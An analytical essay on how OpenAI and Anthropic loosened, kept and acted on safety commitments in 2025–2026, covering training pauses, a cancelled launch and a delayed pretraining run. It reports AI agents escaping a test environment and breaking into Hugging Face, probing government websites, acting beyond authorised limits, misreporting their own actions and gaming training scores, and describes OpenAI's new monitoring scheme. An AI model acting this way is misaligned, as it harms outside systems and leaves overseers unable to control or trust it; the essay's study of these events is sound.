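OpenAI executives overruled some employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2. Less than ten months later, the company canceled the launch of another model because of worrying test results. By then it had also twice stopped training its most advanced models, and in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next one. But both companies had already loosened their written promises to hold back and made them depend partly on their rivals.

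### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. In the new version, it wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

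OpenAI reasoned that a careless release by another developer raises the danger for everyone and leaves less for OpenAI's own safeguards to prevent. Suppose criminals could carry out two serious cyberattacks a year without AI and ten with an unprotected model. While no such model exists, OpenAI's safeguards prevent eight attacks a year. Once a rival releases an unprotected model, those safeguards may prevent only one attack a year, because most criminals will use the rival's model instead. The argument applies to misuse but not to harm that a model does on its own, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to break into someone's computers. If every developer adopted the same clause and stayed only slightly safer than the least safe developer, that developer would set the standard for all of them.

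In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its power to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic will delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

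A competitive shock would affect the two clauses differently. A rival's strong launch would trigger OpenAI's clause only if the new model was both dangerous and poorly protected. The same launch could end Anthropic's commitment by erasing its lead, so that commitment is weakest when the pressure to hurry is greatest. OpenAI also has to announce an adjustment, while Anthropic's clause depends on Anthropic's own view of its position.

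Rivalry very probably helped to weaken this promise, though a weaker promise is not in itself a cut in safety work. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". The same article has a partial counterexample. Anthropic had just refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Customers rewarded a refusal that was public and easy to understand, but they cannot easily see or judge how thorough a safety test is.

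### Limited access to Claude Mythos

Within months of changing its policy, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave access only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By June, Amodei had used it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as one of his examples to explain the risk of AI cyberattacks.

Anthropic limited who could use the model but did not pause its development work. The chosen organisations used the model, and Anthropic built a successor, Mythos 5.1, which it restricted in the same way in September. Limiting access makes misuse by outsiders less likely but does less to prevent the model itself from taking unauthorised actions, as the previous Mythos model had done in UK AISI's tests.

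### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly and then cleared the remaining work case by case.

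OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces whatever behavior earned a high score. Models also learn to work as agents during this stage, and they often learn to game the scoring.

A second concern arose over Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model is at this level if, without a person guiding it, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did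 not yet meet its new security controls.

The largest planned training run was on hold longer and had still not restarted on 18 August, while OpenAI ran smaller training and tests to see how the model behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. By then OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Astra was on sale by 11 September, although at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had published no earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the launch was delayed.

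OpenAI gave different accounts of why it paused training. In its statement of 18 August, it cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities. But it told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training to harden its systems after the break-in. The last account is the most specific and probably the most accurate for the two-week pause, but Astra's rating better explains the controls that followed.

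Fortune also reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. The company had therefore promised at least part of the delay in advance, and it kept that promise. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about less careful rivals in any of its three statements in August and September.

Test results also give some evidence of how OpenAI used the time. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then tested both models on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. With its production safeguards off, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results, and Astra may have recognised some of the tests.

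OpenAI's new monitoring is stronger evidence of safety investment than the pause, because the company has to keep paying for it. Programs now check a model's inner workings at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive programs. If these find a likely serious breach, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company could have used that computing power to make models more capable. But part of the spending closed a gap, since OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools.

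The new controls did not prevent another incident. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its latest models for 11 days after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause did not cover models already on sale.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

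During that second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after internal tests raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

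This delay is the best evidence in any of these episodes against the prediction that developers under pressure will rarely hold back a finished model. OpenAI had a release date and a model with improvements that customers would notice, and they might have missed the fault. But OpenAI had a specific reason for the delay, which fits the related prediction that any remaining delays would respond to particular dangers.

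OpenAI may also have had less to lose by waiting than it seemed. On 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that can't serve all its customers loses fewer sales by delaying a new product. In the invented example of a developer deciding when to stop testing, a week's delay costs $50 million and the developer tests for 4.4 weeks. If a chip shortage halves that cost, the best testing time rises to 4·ln 6, or about 7.2 weeks. The chance of missing a serious fault then falls from 10% to 5%, and the developer looks more careful even though its view of the risk hasn't changed.

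The wait was fairly short in any case. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 18 November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it among the top two models. That was at most seven weeks after GPT-6.1's earliest possible launch date in October.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay at an earlier stage of development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves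 as intended.

Amodei's paragraph about the six-week pause, reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, mentions only pretraining, although some news reports described the pause as a delay to a release. Amodei listed two other delays separately. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, because they weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei gave no length for either delay.

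Anthropic's training delay had a different trigger from OpenAI's delay. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it, and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If so, the decision doesn't fit the prediction that specific dangers will prompt delays, although that prediction concerned finished models. Postponing a training run is easier in one respect, because no customer is waiting for a product with a release date.

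Anthropic continued its research and its work on other models, which leaves doubt about how much it gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices. Amodei said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

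The transfers are a real increase in safety investment if they last, and they are easier to check than a pause. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could in principle determine how many people moved and how the computers were used in December.

### Other reasons to wait

These delays came after incidents, worrying test results or, in Anthropic's case, a decision to raise its standard. None followed a rival's launch, so they don't tell us how either company would behave in the weeks after a competitive shock. But they show that developers can exercise restraint despite intense everyday rivalry, although caution was not the only possible motive.

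Both companies had political reasons to look careful. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay, which suggests that nobody ordered it. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives met President Trump. Anthropic made its announcement a few weeks after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against the industry, and Amodei used the same essay to propose a law. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research into breaking codes, but there is no sign that this request caused any of the model delays.

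AI developers faced legal pressure both for and against caution. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The California suit came too late to explain OpenAI's pauses, though OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated it.

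Employees were probably a stronger influence. Siddiqui links OpenAI's caution in September to resignations and former researchers' warnings. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares. A lab that competes for a small number of researchers can lose them by appearing reckless. This is central to Amodei's case for a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

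That is a plausible way for competition to increase safety effort, and it has no close equivalent in the older industries. But Amodei gives no figures, and recruits can judge only what they have heard about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. He also objects that leading the race to raise standards makes everyone else race too.

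Anthropic's finances may have made it easier to wait. It listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial offering on record. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence that they welcomed it, particularly since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated that weekend.

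### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would lose half its lead by stopping all its work for six weeks, but it postponed only one kind of work.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan used to calibrate a model of the race. In the forecast, postponing the run delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A lab can spend the six weeks finding better training methods and then use them in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and it depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up.

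Another of Anthropic's commitments may slow progress more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland expects that keeping such a rule throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months.

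METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. Stopping all that work for six weeks would have offset only part of the speedup. A lab working at double speed for the other 46 weeks of a year would still make about 77% more progress than it had the year before.

But a delay can do more than slow progress. If Anthropic uses the time to make its model weights much harder to steal, the public benefits even if the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only three days. Forecasts of abilities and the length of the pause don't measure that benefit.

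### Whether rivals slowed down too

When one company pauses, its rivals can relax or press their advantage, and models of mutual restraint give different predictions about which to expect. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic did not follow. It said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the following month.

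Google released models faster still. Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. That run began around the end of OpenAI's second pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1. The timing may well be a coincidence, because a company can't produce four models from nothing in seven weeks, so Google must have planned most of them earlier. Google could still have chosen the release dates to exploit a gap, but no public evidence shows that it did. The sequence does rule out a general slowdown in releases that autumn.

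The companies' leaders nevertheless called for a coordinated slowdown. At a staff meeting in early September, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival labs. Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models' abilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face break-in could do catastrophic damage. His plan began with placing outside evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic adopted at once. Common limits on speed would follow, first among democratic countries and then worldwide. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without making them give up their commercial advantage.

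A limit on all developers would hurt Anthropic less than a limit on Anthropic alone, and it would preserve their current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. A rule that stops others from catching up with the leader also benefits the public if it gives safety research time to catch up.

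Amodei still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends this with a hypothetical. If the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic develops AI quickly and 60% if somebody else does, Anthropic would make things worse by dropping out. The argument fails if dropping out would slow the others enough to raise their chance of a good outcome above 80%. It also relies on Anthropic judging itself careful, and each of its rivals could make the same claim. Lifland instead argues that American developers should pause research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that they are serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

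OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal praises competition because it "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. In the first days of December, no rival had matched Anthropic's training delay.
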